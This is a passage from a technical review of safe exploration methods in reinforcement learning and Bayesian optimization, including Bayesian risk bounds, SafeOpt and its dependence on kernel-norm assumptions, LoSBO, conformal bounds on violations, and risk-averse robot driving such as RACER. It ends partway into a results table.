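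Cantelli's inequality makes the rule stricter than it looks. Under the agent's belief, the exact probability that the risk is below 0.33 is 73% for A and about 89% for B, so both would pass an exact test at 50% confidence. At 80% confidence, only B would pass, as in the table.

The agent will eventually allow A, once *q* drops below about 0.23. But *q* depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried A, so the agent could choose B on every visit and still come to accept A without learning more about it. This breaks the deadlock in which a cautious agent never collects data about an action it refuses, but it does so by making the agent less cautious. It also works only if A's mean risk is within the limit. With prior counts of 1 and 1, A's mean risk would be 0.333, and the agent would refuse A however low *q* fell.

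### Crossing the bridge

On the bridge task, the agent moves in its chosen direction 96% of the time and otherwise slips in a random direction. It can see which squares are unsafe up to two steps away. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, while entering an unsafe square (a fall) ends the episode with no reward. Episodes also end after 400 steps.

Mitta and colleagues tested three priors. The uniform prior gives each of the five possible outcomes a count of 1. The other two raise only the count for the intended direction, to 12 in the weak prior and 96 in the accurate prior. The accurate prior therefore gives the intended direction its true probability of 96%. The baseline was Q-learning with a penalty for falls, and the results are averages over ten runs.

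| Agent | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Falls | Falls per 100 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform prior | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 | 10.8 |
| Uniform prior | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 | 27.9 |
| Weak prior | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 | 6.4 |
| Weak prior | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accurate prior | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| Accurate prior | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
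| Q-learning with penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 | 66.0 |

The totals for Q-learning come from three times as many episodes as most of the others, so the last column is a better comparison, and the gap there is still large. The uniform prior with the looser limit is the most informative case, because that agent began with no information about which way its actions would move it and still fell about a sixth as often as Q-learning.

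Caution also sped up learning. This agent came close to the best possible policy within about 200 episodes, and in fewer than 150 with the accurate prior and the strictest limit. About half of the Q-learning runs never came that close, and the rest needed between 300 and 1,500 episodes. Early Q-learning episodes usually ended in a fall before the agent reached the bridge, whereas the cautious agents survived long enough to find the goal.

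The accurate prior led to more falls than the weak one at the same limit of 0.01. The weak prior gives each wrong direction a 6.25% chance instead of 1%, so its agent overestimated the risk of slipping and kept one square further from the edge. The agent with the accurate prior correctly judged the risk of walking beside an unsafe square to be about 1%, and took that risk repeatedly.

Tightening the limit from 0.33 to 0.01 made the agent with the uniform prior fall more often. Because it didn't know how its actions would move it, it judged every action near an unsafe square to be too risky and went into safety mode, where the limit gives no protection. It then picked an action at random, and if it didn't fall, that action looked safest from then on. Suppose one neighbouring square is unsafe and only the next step counts. Every action starts with an estimated 1/5 chance of a fall. After one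 uneventful "stay", the estimate for staying drops to 1/6, so the agent stays again. After 95 uneventful stays, that estimate is 1%, while the estimate for every untried action is still 20%. In one run, the agent kept choosing "stay" on one square until it slipped off.

A later method, from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a milder version of this problem. Its agent also learns a model while restricting its own actions. It may find an imperfect route early and then be unable to leave it, because less familiar states look riskier. An optimistic version of the restriction, which blocks actions only when past experience indicates danger, lets the agent explore more.

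The results also depend on which actions are available. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the agent with the weak prior and the 0.01 limit crossed the bridge only 17.6 times in 500 episodes, down from 384.6, and fell 14.5 times. They suggest that the limit was too strict. The prior probably contributed, since a count of 12 for the intended direction and one for each of the eight other outcomes gives the intended direction a probability of only 60%.

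### Pacman, and a missing comparison

The second task was a small version of Pacman with about 4,000 states, in which the agent must collect two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost. The prior was uniform and the limit was 0.33. The ghost caught the agent 77 times in 311 episodes with a two-step horizon and 68 times in 275 episodes with a three-step horizon. Q-learning lost all 1,500 episodes.

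The two cautious agents have almost the same failure rate, just under 25%, but only because training stopped once the overall success rate passed 75%. The agent with the longer horizon reached that point sooner, with nine fewer failures. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be luck. Mitta and colleagues add that a longer horizon raises every risk estimate, so a lower risk limit might have had the same effect.

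Neither task shows how much the variance term contributes. The only baseline has no risk estimate, so the improvement could come from the mean risk, the prior or the two-step lookahead. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that these can achieve a lot. Its method used transition counts but only a single estimate of the risk, without a variance. On early visits to a state, the agent could take only the action with the lowest estimated risk, and more actions became available later.

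On a similar slippery grid, that agent had no failures in 500 episodes, but it failed in 36.48% of episodes with its safety mechanism switched off. In a larger Pacman game, the mechanism cut the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77%. The tasks differ too much to compare the two methods directly. Mitta and colleagues would have needed to run their own agent without the variance to measure how much the variance helps.

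They also didn't compare their agent with algorithms designed to respect a cost constraint. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two of these, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on a similar 400-state bridge.

### What the bound needs

The bound applies to the agent's belief about the risk, although the abstract describes safety violations themselves as "bounded at any point during learning". It is informative about real falls only if there are finitely many states, the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent recognizes every unsafe state within the horizon. The horizon therefore can't extend beyond what the agent can observe.

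The prior matters most when data are scarce. Suppose an agent starts with the accurate prior from the bridge but moves on much more slippery ground, where 40% of moves go wrong. After 10 moves with 4 slips, its estimate is only 8/110, or 7%. After 100 moves with 40 slips, it is still only 22%. The large prior count makes the agent confident in its wrong estimate, so the variance term offers little protection.

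The variance is itself an approximation. Suppose a fall requires two slips in a row, with probabilities *x* and *y*. The method estimates the variance of their product as

$$V \approx \bar y^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \bar x^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

which leaves out Var(*x*)Var(*y*). If both probabilities have the same uncertainty as action A above, the estimate is 14% too low. With as much data as for action B, it's only 3% too low. The method also treats uncertainty about different squares as independent. If one patch of ice makes both squares equally slippery, so that *x* and *y* are the same unknown number, the true variance in the first case is about three times the estimate.

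Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent tries every reachable action in every reachable state infinitely often. A cautious agent avoids some of those actions, and the theorem does not bound the number of falls in the first 500 episodes. The confidence *q* approaches zero with repeated visits, so the only remaining requirement is that the mean risk be within the limit.

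### Why the method stays small

The agent learns about each action in each state separately, so a hundred slips on one square don't change its estimates for the next, even if both are covered in the same ice. This is tolerable with 400 squares, but a robot with a camera will almost never see exactly the same image twice, so nearly all its counts would stay at their starting values.

*Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) points out that with a Dirichlet prior over a large state space, an agent can need many examples to learn that most outcomes are very unlikely. If the bridge agent gave a count of 1 to all 400 squares instead of just the nearby ones, then after 40 moves that all went as intended, it would give the intended square a probability of only 41/440, or 9%. Even the "uninformative" prior in the experiments therefore contained useful knowledge about which squares the agent could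 reach.

Ideally, the agent would also consider what it could learn from an action before taking it. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes how to do this by treating the counts as part of the state, but the resulting problem has infinitely many states. Mitta and colleagues avoid this by holding the counts fixed while they compute the risk, so the agent doesn't account for how a cautious first trial could make later trials safer. Methods for larger problems replace the table of counts with a learned model that can generalize between similar states, and must then estimate how reliable the model's predictions are.

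## SafeOpt: a safety guarantee and the assumption it rests on

A Gaussian process can use a measurement at one point to narrow its estimates at nearby points, which the bridge agent's table of counts cannot do. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues used this property in SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of an unknown system while trying only settings that earlier measurements indicate are safe. They proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never makes an unsafe trial. But the proof requires a number that describes how smooth the unknown system is, which users almost never have.

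SafeOpt chooses settings, not individual actions. One trial might be a few seconds of flying a small drone with controller setting *x*. The result is a noisy measurement of *f*(*x*), a score for how well the flight went. The trial is unsafe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold *h*. One trial doesn't change the conditions for the next. This makes the problem easier than most reinforcement learning, where a bad action can leave the agent in a bad state.

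### How the safe set grows

The user must supply at least one setting that is already known to be safe, since otherwise nothing would justify the first trial. After each trial, a Gaussian process gives every setting a mean μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), and SafeOpt forms a confidence range from ℓ(*x*) to *u*(*x*):

$$\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

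(Sui and colleagues write the multiplier as √β, but most later papers write β.) If the true function lies inside this range everywhere, any setting where the lower end of the range is at least *h* is safe. In the simplest version of the algorithm, these settings form the safe set, and every trial uses a setting from it.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0, and the model predicts a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for an untried setting. With β = 2, the lower end of the confidence interval is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the algorithm classifies the setting as safe. With β = 4, the lower end is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the algorithm rejects it. The decision changes at β ≈ 3.33 even though the measurements are the same, so the safety claim depends on choosing β correctly.

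The version with the main proof is stricter and uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how fast *f* can change between settings. A new setting *x′* joins the safe set only if some setting *x* already in the set satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*, where *d* is the distance between them. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the Lipschitz constant and relies on the confidence range alone. This variant became popular in robotics.

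SafeOpt tries the safe setting with the widest range among two groups, potential maximizers and potential expanders. Potential maximizers might be the best setting, because the upper end of their range is at least as high as the best lower end found so far. Potential expanders are settings where a good result would let new settings join the safe set. As the ranges near the edge of the safe set narrow, more settings clear the threshold and the set grows. SafeOpt can't jump over a band of unsafe settings to reach better ones on the other side, so the theorem guarantees only a result close to the best reachable setting.

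Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version that didn't seek out expanders and with an ordinary algorithm that ignored safety. On 100 random functions, both versions of SafeOpt very rarely sampled below the threshold, while the ordinary algorithm often did. The version without expanders found worse settings on average, because it sometimes got stuck at the edge of its safe set. These functions came from the same Gaussian process that the algorithms used as their model, so the model was right by construction. They also tested the algorithms on experimental data from 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad electrode setting can be painful. The ordinary algorithm soon crossed the threshold, while SafeOpt first explored much of the reachable set.

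### From settings to states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to an agent that moves between states. A harmless state may have no safe way out, so the paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set of safe states only if the agent can also reach it and return from it safely. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns how its actions change the state, and treats a state as safe if its controller can provably bring the system back to rest from there. This safe region grows as the learned model improves. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adapted the requirement of a safe return to environments where the same move can have different outcomes.

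### The number behind β

The guarantee requires the confidence range to contain *f* at every setting and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use modern bounds for this, which can be written as

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}} .$$

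*R* bounds the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and *K*ₜ contains the kernel values between the settings tried so far. A user can compute the second term from these. *B* is harder to determine. It is an upper bound on the norm of *f* in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions that can be built from the chosen kernel.

The norm measures how large and how jagged a function is, relative to that kernel. Suppose the kernel assigns a correlation of 0.9 to two nearby settings. A function that equals 1 at both settings can have a norm as low as 1.03, while a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other must have a norm of at least 4.47. Both functions are equally far from zero at the two settings, but the second needs a larger norm because it changes much faster between them.

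Since *B* is added directly to β, a norm bound of 10 makes β at least 10. The algorithm could then try the setting with a mean of 1 only if its deviation were below 0.1, instead of 0.3.

### Why users guess

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that an engineer could use to derive an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Some require exact values of the function, which the user doesn't know. Others describe the norm as a kind of energy that is high when the function oscillates quickly. This helps intuition, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether the norm of a drone's performance score is 3 or 300.

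Measurements generally can't show that *B* is high enough either. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that a finite set of data generally gives only an underestimate of the norm. Measuring 1 and −1 at the two settings above proves that the norm is at least 4.47, but the function could still have a sharp spike between the measured points. The user can't choose *B* by trial and error, because they would discover that it was too low by having an accident.

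Most implementations therefore ignore the formula and fix β at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid value, and they infer from the original paper's description that it used a heuristic too. The original formula would have been hard to use even with a known norm:

$$\beta_t^2 = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

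Here γₜ measures how much *t* trials could reveal about the function. With a norm bound of 10, δ = 0.01 and γₜ of only 1, the multiplier is already about 315 at the tenth trial. A setting with a mean of 1 would then need a deviation of about 0.003.

The newer bounds are much tighter, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3 instead. The review says this often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. That is a fair defence of using a constant when an occasional crash is acceptable, but it doesn't support a claim of proven safety.

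### How often the guess fails

To measure the consequences, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run and δ = 0.01. A violation is a run with at least one unsafe trial. The last column gives the quality of the chosen setting, from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

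| Version | Violations, all functions | Violations, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
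| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With this δ, the theorem limits violations to 1% for each function, so the average across functions is the wrong figure to check. In the second row, the average is 0.859%, below the limit, but violations on the worst function were 13 times as frequent as the limit allows. Someone tuning a robot has only one function and can't know whether it is the worst one.

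The paper's most striking example of the danger of β = 2 is the worst of its hundred functions, which had violations in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The average of about 4% represents the set better, but it is still far too high for equipment that a single failure could destroy. Neither figure predicts how often real users would have accidents, since that depends on functions nobody has measured.

Violations can occur even with a correct norm if the kernel is wrong. In another test, the kernel's lengthscale, the distance over which the function varies, was set to four times its true value, and violations occurred in 12.57% of runs. (The paper also reports 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function, which is inconsistent with the 12.57% average because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average.) The 2026 review also cites a practical case, in which Wischnewski and colleagues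 reported safety violations in 2019 after misspecifying the parameters of their Gaussian process.

Choosing a very large bound to be on the safe side leads to the opposite failure. Suppose the starting setting has an exactly measured value of 1, the threshold is 0 and the deviation before any data is 1. The kernel is the common squared exponential, which has a length scale, the distance over which values stay similar. Using the confidence range alone, the algorithm can then move at most

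$$\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1 + 1/\beta^2\big)}$$

length scales on its first step. This is 0.47 for β = 2, 0.10 for β = 10 and 0.05 for β = 20. SafeOpt works on a grid of settings. If neighbouring settings are 0.08 length scales apart, an algorithm with β = 20 can't reach any of them. It can only repeat its first measurement, which adds no information, so it never moves.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) present the same results to control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, without new experiments. They conclude that SafeOpt and related algorithms cannot currently be made reliably safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

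### Replacing the norm with a limit on slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. After measuring a value *y* at setting *x*, LoSBO adds a setting *x′* to the safe set if

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. For example, suppose the measured value is 1, the error is at most 0.1, the function can't change by more than 2 per unit of distance and the threshold is 0. Then every setting within a distance of 0.45 is safe. The true value at the measured setting is at least 0.9, and over a distance of 0.45 it can fall by at most 0.9.

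This argument doesn't use probability, β or the norm. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can only waste trials. A user can therefore adjust β freely, even during a run. In the experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations and found better settings than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

In their tests of LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues calculated *L* from the true function and added a 10% margin, which no real user could do. The results show that LoSBO works well when its assumption holds, but not how often engineers would get *L* right. If the function in the example could change by 4 per unit, its value at a distance of 0.45 could be as low as −0.9. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO also has no proof that it will find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore some unusual functions properly, although they found none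 in their tests.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that estimating the Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. In one of their examples, a system's distance from its target is multiplied by *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the system slowly approaches the target, and with *a* = 1.0001 it moves away exponentially, so a tiny change in the setting causes an enormous change in the score. A Lipschitz constant large enough to cover this steep change would allow only very small steps everywhere else.

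Still, LoSBO's assumption is easier to check. An engineer can often estimate how strongly a machine responds to a change in one of its settings, and check the estimate against physics or a good simulator. The rover method of Murali and colleagues assumes a similar limit on how sharply safety can change. The 2026 review recommends finding the constant through sensitivity analysis or simulation, but warns that this is "not trivial".

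### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but estimate it as the trials proceed. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far, apart from noise. It can compute each function's norm because it constructed the function, and it sets the bound near the high end of these norms. As measurements accumulate, the random functions resemble the true one more closely and the estimate becomes tighter.

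The method needs a new assumption to connect these random functions with the real one. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), an earlier version, assumed that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. The 2025 paper assumes that the true norm is like one more independent draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. The guarantee follows because a new draw is unlikely to exceed nearly all of a thousand others. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a Bayesian prior on the unknown function. The user no longer has to guess a number, but has to trust the procedure that generates the random functions. If the real function is more jagged than the random ones, the estimate of its norm can be too low.

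The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With the values used in the experiments, the norm estimate is high enough with probability at least 0.9, and the confidence range is valid with probability at least 0.99. A whole run is therefore safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%, and this bound itself holds with 99% confidence. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But the test was favourable, because these functions were weighted sums of kernel functions, like the random ones.

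Tokmak and colleagues also ran more demanding tests, starting from policies that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had trained in simulators, including ones of a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. They changed the simulated conditions, for instance by adding wind, and let their algorithm adjust each policy by adding a constant to every action. It improved the reward in all six environments without violating the safety threshold. SafeOpt often violated the threshold when given a low guess for the norm, in some cases crashing the lander, and with a high guess it mostly explored little or stopped early. The tests didn't include LoSBO, which would have been a more informative comparison than SafeOpt.

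Part of the improvement came from estimating a separate norm for small regions around each tried setting. The function may be smooth where the agent is working even if it is very jagged in unsafe regions, so a local estimate allows larger steps. It also allows a finer grid, which matters because SafeOpt's grid becomes impractical beyond about three parameters. On a real pendulum, the method tuned two controller parameters over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment. Even if the experiments had been independent, 30 safe results would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%.

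Wenzel and colleagues offer a better-founded estimate of the norm. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, track how the lower bound on the norm rises, and extrapolate to the value it is approaching. However, the function must be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and the measurements must be noise-free and safe to take anywhere. The method therefore suits functions that a computer can evaluate without risk, but it can't be used on a robot whose dangerous settings are still unknown.

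Many recent methods still assume that the bound is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norm is known. Vignola and colleagues' "known limit" on the error of the prior model is also a bound on an RKHS norm. The planning methods ActSafe and SOOPER make related assumptions.

### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) lets the user choose a tolerable fraction α of unsafe trials instead of aiming for zero. The algorithm adjusts β during the run to stay within that fraction. It does this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that correct a model's uncertainty estimates using its past errors. The guarantee holds for any function, whatever its norm or slope.

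The algorithm keeps a running score Δ, which determines β. After each trial it updates the score by

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha'),$$

where err is 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment and α′ is slightly lower than α. When Δ is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm trusts the mean alone. As Δ rises towards 1, β grows without limit. At 1 or above, the algorithm tries only settings from the original safe set.

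In a run of 50 trials with α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, α′ is about 0.276. If the first trial is unsafe, Δ rises to 1.45 and the algorithm returns to a known safe setting. That trial is safe, so Δ falls to 0.90 and β becomes 1.6. After a second safe trial β is 0.45, and after a third it is 0 again. Each violation makes the algorithm more cautious for a few trials, and together these periods keep the total to at most 15 unsafe trials out of 50.

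Zhang, Park and Simeone tested this with a Gaussian process that assumed the safety function varied over distances three times longer than the true ones. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, had a violation rate above 30% for a substantial part of the run. The conformal method stayed within its 30% limit throughout and found a slightly better setting. When the kernel and the norm bound were correct, SafeOpt had no violations, and its final setting was almost as good as the one the conformal method found with a 10% limit.

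The method still needs a safe starting point and feedback after each trial on whether it was unsafe. If this feedback is noisy, whoever runs the method must know a limit on the probability of large errors, and the guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability. The guarantee also limits how many trials are unsafe but not how bad they are. One of Zhang, Park and Simeone's applications is film recommendation, where an unsafe trial means suggesting a film that the user rates below 4 out of 5. A few such suggestions do little harm, but a single unsafe trial could destroy a drone.

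## Robots that drive slowly until they are confident

SafeOpt needs a limit on how sharply the outcome can change. A robot that steers by camera has no such limit, because images of an open doorway and a glass door may differ by only a few pixels. For robots like this, some researchers have given up on guaranteeing safety and tried to make accidents less damaging. They let the robot crash at low speed until it can predict crashes well enough to drive faster.

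### Gentle collisions first

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tested this idea on a small quadrotor drone and a tenth-scale car. A neural network receives a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and outputs a score *f*. The logistic function *L*(*y*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns the score into a probability of collision. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they combined dropout with an ensemble, giving each network its own random resample of the data. The robot then uses a pessimistic probability and multiplies it by a penalty that grows with the square of its speed *v*:

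$$\tilde P = L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{\text{std}}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]}\Big), \qquad \text{collision cost} = \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\tilde P\, v^2 .$$

The standard deviation is calculated from the networks' scores, not their collision probabilities, because the logistic function shrinks differences between scores when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Scores from −12 to −4, for example, all give a collision probability below 2%.

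Suppose the mean score is −3 in two places, which corresponds to a collision probability of 4.7%. The standard deviation is 0.5 in the familiar place and 2 in the unfamiliar one. With λ_std = 1, the pessimistic probabilities are 7.6% and 26.9%. If the robot is also penalized for the squared shortfall from a target speed of 1.6 m/s, and λ_coll is 10, the speed that minimizes its total penalty is 1.6/(1 + 10*P̃*). The robot therefore drives at 0.91 m/s in the familiar place and 0.43 m/s in the unfamiliar one, without a programmed rule for slowing down.

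In simulation, the drone had to learn to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 m/s. Without the uncertainty term, it came close to the target speed but had high-speed collisions while learning. Adding the term made collisions fewer and slower. Larger values of λ_std also slowed learning, and with the largest values the drone never reached the target performance.

Any penalty on speed might have done the same, so Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 didn't make training safer, and they made the final flying worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone performed badly, which is unsurprising because adding 100 to almost any score gives a collision probability of practically 1. Raising λ_coll without the uncertainty term didn't reduce collisions either. These comparisons are the best evidence in the paper because they distinguish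 the effect of slowing down in the right places from that of slowing down everywhere.

There is less evidence from real hardware. The real drone had to fly around a single obstacle, and its training started from six human demonstrations, two of which ended in crashes. Over five training runs with each version, the cautious version had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but flew less well at the end. A pilot took over whenever a crash looked imminent, and each intervention counted as a collision, so the totals depend partly on the pilot's judgement. The car was allowed to crash at full speed. It had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s with the uncertainty term than without it, but this figure comes from only two runs of about 15 minutes each. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision.

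In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Lütjens, Everett and How (2018) extended the method to moving pedestrians in simulation. They penalized uncertainty about collisions without tying the penalty to speed, because slowing down isn't always safe, for example on a highway. After training, their policy collided less often than one without the penalty in three of four unfamiliar conditions, such as noisy sensor readings, and about as often in the fourth. Training itself was not cautious, because the penalty started out negative, which led the agent to seek out uncertainty at first. This helped it avoid getting stuck with a bad policy. The uncertainty estimate did not rise significantly when the researchers replaced cooperative pedestrians with uncooperative ones, although this was one of the dangers that motivated the work.

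### An ensemble that predicts returns

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) drops the separate collision predictor and has no separate cost or cost budget. Its agent predicts the whole distribution of its return, which is the total future reward with later rewards discounted, instead of just the average. It uses an ensemble of networks called critics, each of which assigns probabilities to a set of possible returns. The car earns no reward after a crash, so a small chance of crashing appears as a small probability of a low return.

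The policy maximizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the return. At the main setting, α = 0.9, this is the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes. RACER computes it for the mixture of the critics' distributions, which gives each critic equal weight. If *Z*₁ to *Z*_N are the individual predictions and *Ẑ* is the mixture, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat Z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i) .$$

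The reason is that the worst tenth of the mixture can come mostly from the gloomiest critics, while the average on the right takes a tenth from each critic, including the cheerful ones. The proof uses another way of writing CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{a}\Big\{a - \tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For any fixed *a*, the value for the mixture is the average of the critics' values. The mixture has to use one *a* for all of them, while each critic on its own can use whichever *a* gives it the highest value, so the average on the right can't be smaller. (The paper's appendix treats the mixture as a weighted sum of random variables, which is a different object, but the inequality is correct.)

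For a numerical example, suppose that a safe drive has a return of 100 and a rollover has a return of 0. Two critics predict the probability of a rollover:

| Rollover probabilities | Mean return | Average of the two CVaRs | CVaR of the mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0.20 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.10 | 95 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 95 | 50 | 50 |

In the first row, one critic gives a CVaR of 100 and the other gives 0, for an average of 50. The mixture of their predictions has a 10% chance of a rollover, which accounts for all of the worst tenth of outcomes, so its CVaR is 0. One critic's low estimate is enough to make the agent avoid the action, even though the mean return is still 90.

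In a simulated rollover that Stachowicz and Levine examined, only one critic had detected the danger. The mean return stayed high, but the CVaR of the mixture fell sharply. According to the project's website, *racer epistemic rl*, the average of the critics' separate CVaRs changed much less.

The table also shows that mixing the critics' predictions erases the difference between ignorance and chance. The mixture's CVaR is the same in the first and second rows, and the same in the third and fourth, although the critics disagree in one row of each pair and agree in the other. RACER would treat the five networks from the first section, with crash probabilities from 0.02 to 0.40, the same as five networks that all predicted 0.10. The ensemble still helps, since a single network might have been one of those that predicted 0.02, but RACER adds no separate penalty for disagreement.

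In the third row, the two CVaR figures are equal even though the critics disagree. Stachowicz and Levine give a similar counterexample. They prove that the gap between the figures can't exceed a measure of how far the critics' worst cases differ from the mixture's, but disagreement doesn't guarantee a gap. On randomly generated smooth distributions, though, the gap and the disagreement rose closely together.

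One way to penalize disagreement between critics is to apply a risk measure twice, first to each critic's distribution and then across the critics. *SENTINEL* (2021) did this in a simulated highway task with ten cars. If the second step takes the worse of the two critics' scores, the third row of the table scores 0 and the fourth scores 50, so the agent is more cautious when the critics disagree. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a method for driving in traffic, also measures disagreement between critics separately from the spread within each critic's distribution.

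RACER also discourages unfamiliar actions by training its critics to predict a wide range of returns for actions beyond the current limits and a narrow range for familiar ones. If a critic spreads its prediction evenly from 0 to 100, the mean is 50 but the CVaR is only 5. This lowers the score of an untested action even when all the critics make the same prediction.

### Raising the speed limit

The car's policy chooses a steering angle and a target speed. RACER starts with a low maximum speed and raises it during training. It squeezes the requested speed *a* between the current limits *v*⁻ and *v*⁺ with a smooth function:

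$$\mathrm{softclip}(a) = \eta\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{a-\mu}{\eta}\Big) + \mu, \qquad \eta = \frac{v^+ - v^-}{2}, \quad \mu = \frac{v^+ + v^-}{2}.$$

With speed limits of 0 and 2 m/s, a request for 1 m/s passes unchanged, while a request for 3 m/s becomes 1.96 m/s. Once the upper limit reaches 4 m/s, the 3 m/s request becomes 2.92 m/s.

The agent also learns the upper limit. After each batch of data, it moves *v*⁺ slightly in the direction that improves the predicted CVaR. If the critics' predictions for higher speeds are uncertain, the worst tenth of predicted outcomes is poor and the limit stays low. As the car gains experience near the limit, predictions for speeds just above it become more certain, and the limit rises.

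RACER's rising speed limit resembles SafeOpt's growing set of safe settings, but RACER makes no explicit assumption about smoothness. It relies on neural networks to generalize correctly from one speed to the next, and nobody has stated the conditions under which they do. The same critics guide both the policy and the speed limit, so if their uncertainty estimates are too low, both safeguards weaken.

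### Fewer rollovers in simulation

Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a simulated off-road car that had to drive to a series of random goals on flat or bumpy ground. A rollover counted as a failure and ended the episode. In a third task, called Cheetah, a simulated running robot had to stay upright. Each method trained for 250,000 steps with five seeds. The main baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no special treatment of risk. The table gives total failures during training, with the standard deviation across seeds, and the final policy's speed in metres per second.

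| Method | Flat: failures | Flat: speed | Bumpy: failures | Bumpy: speed | Cheetah: failures | Cheetah: speed |
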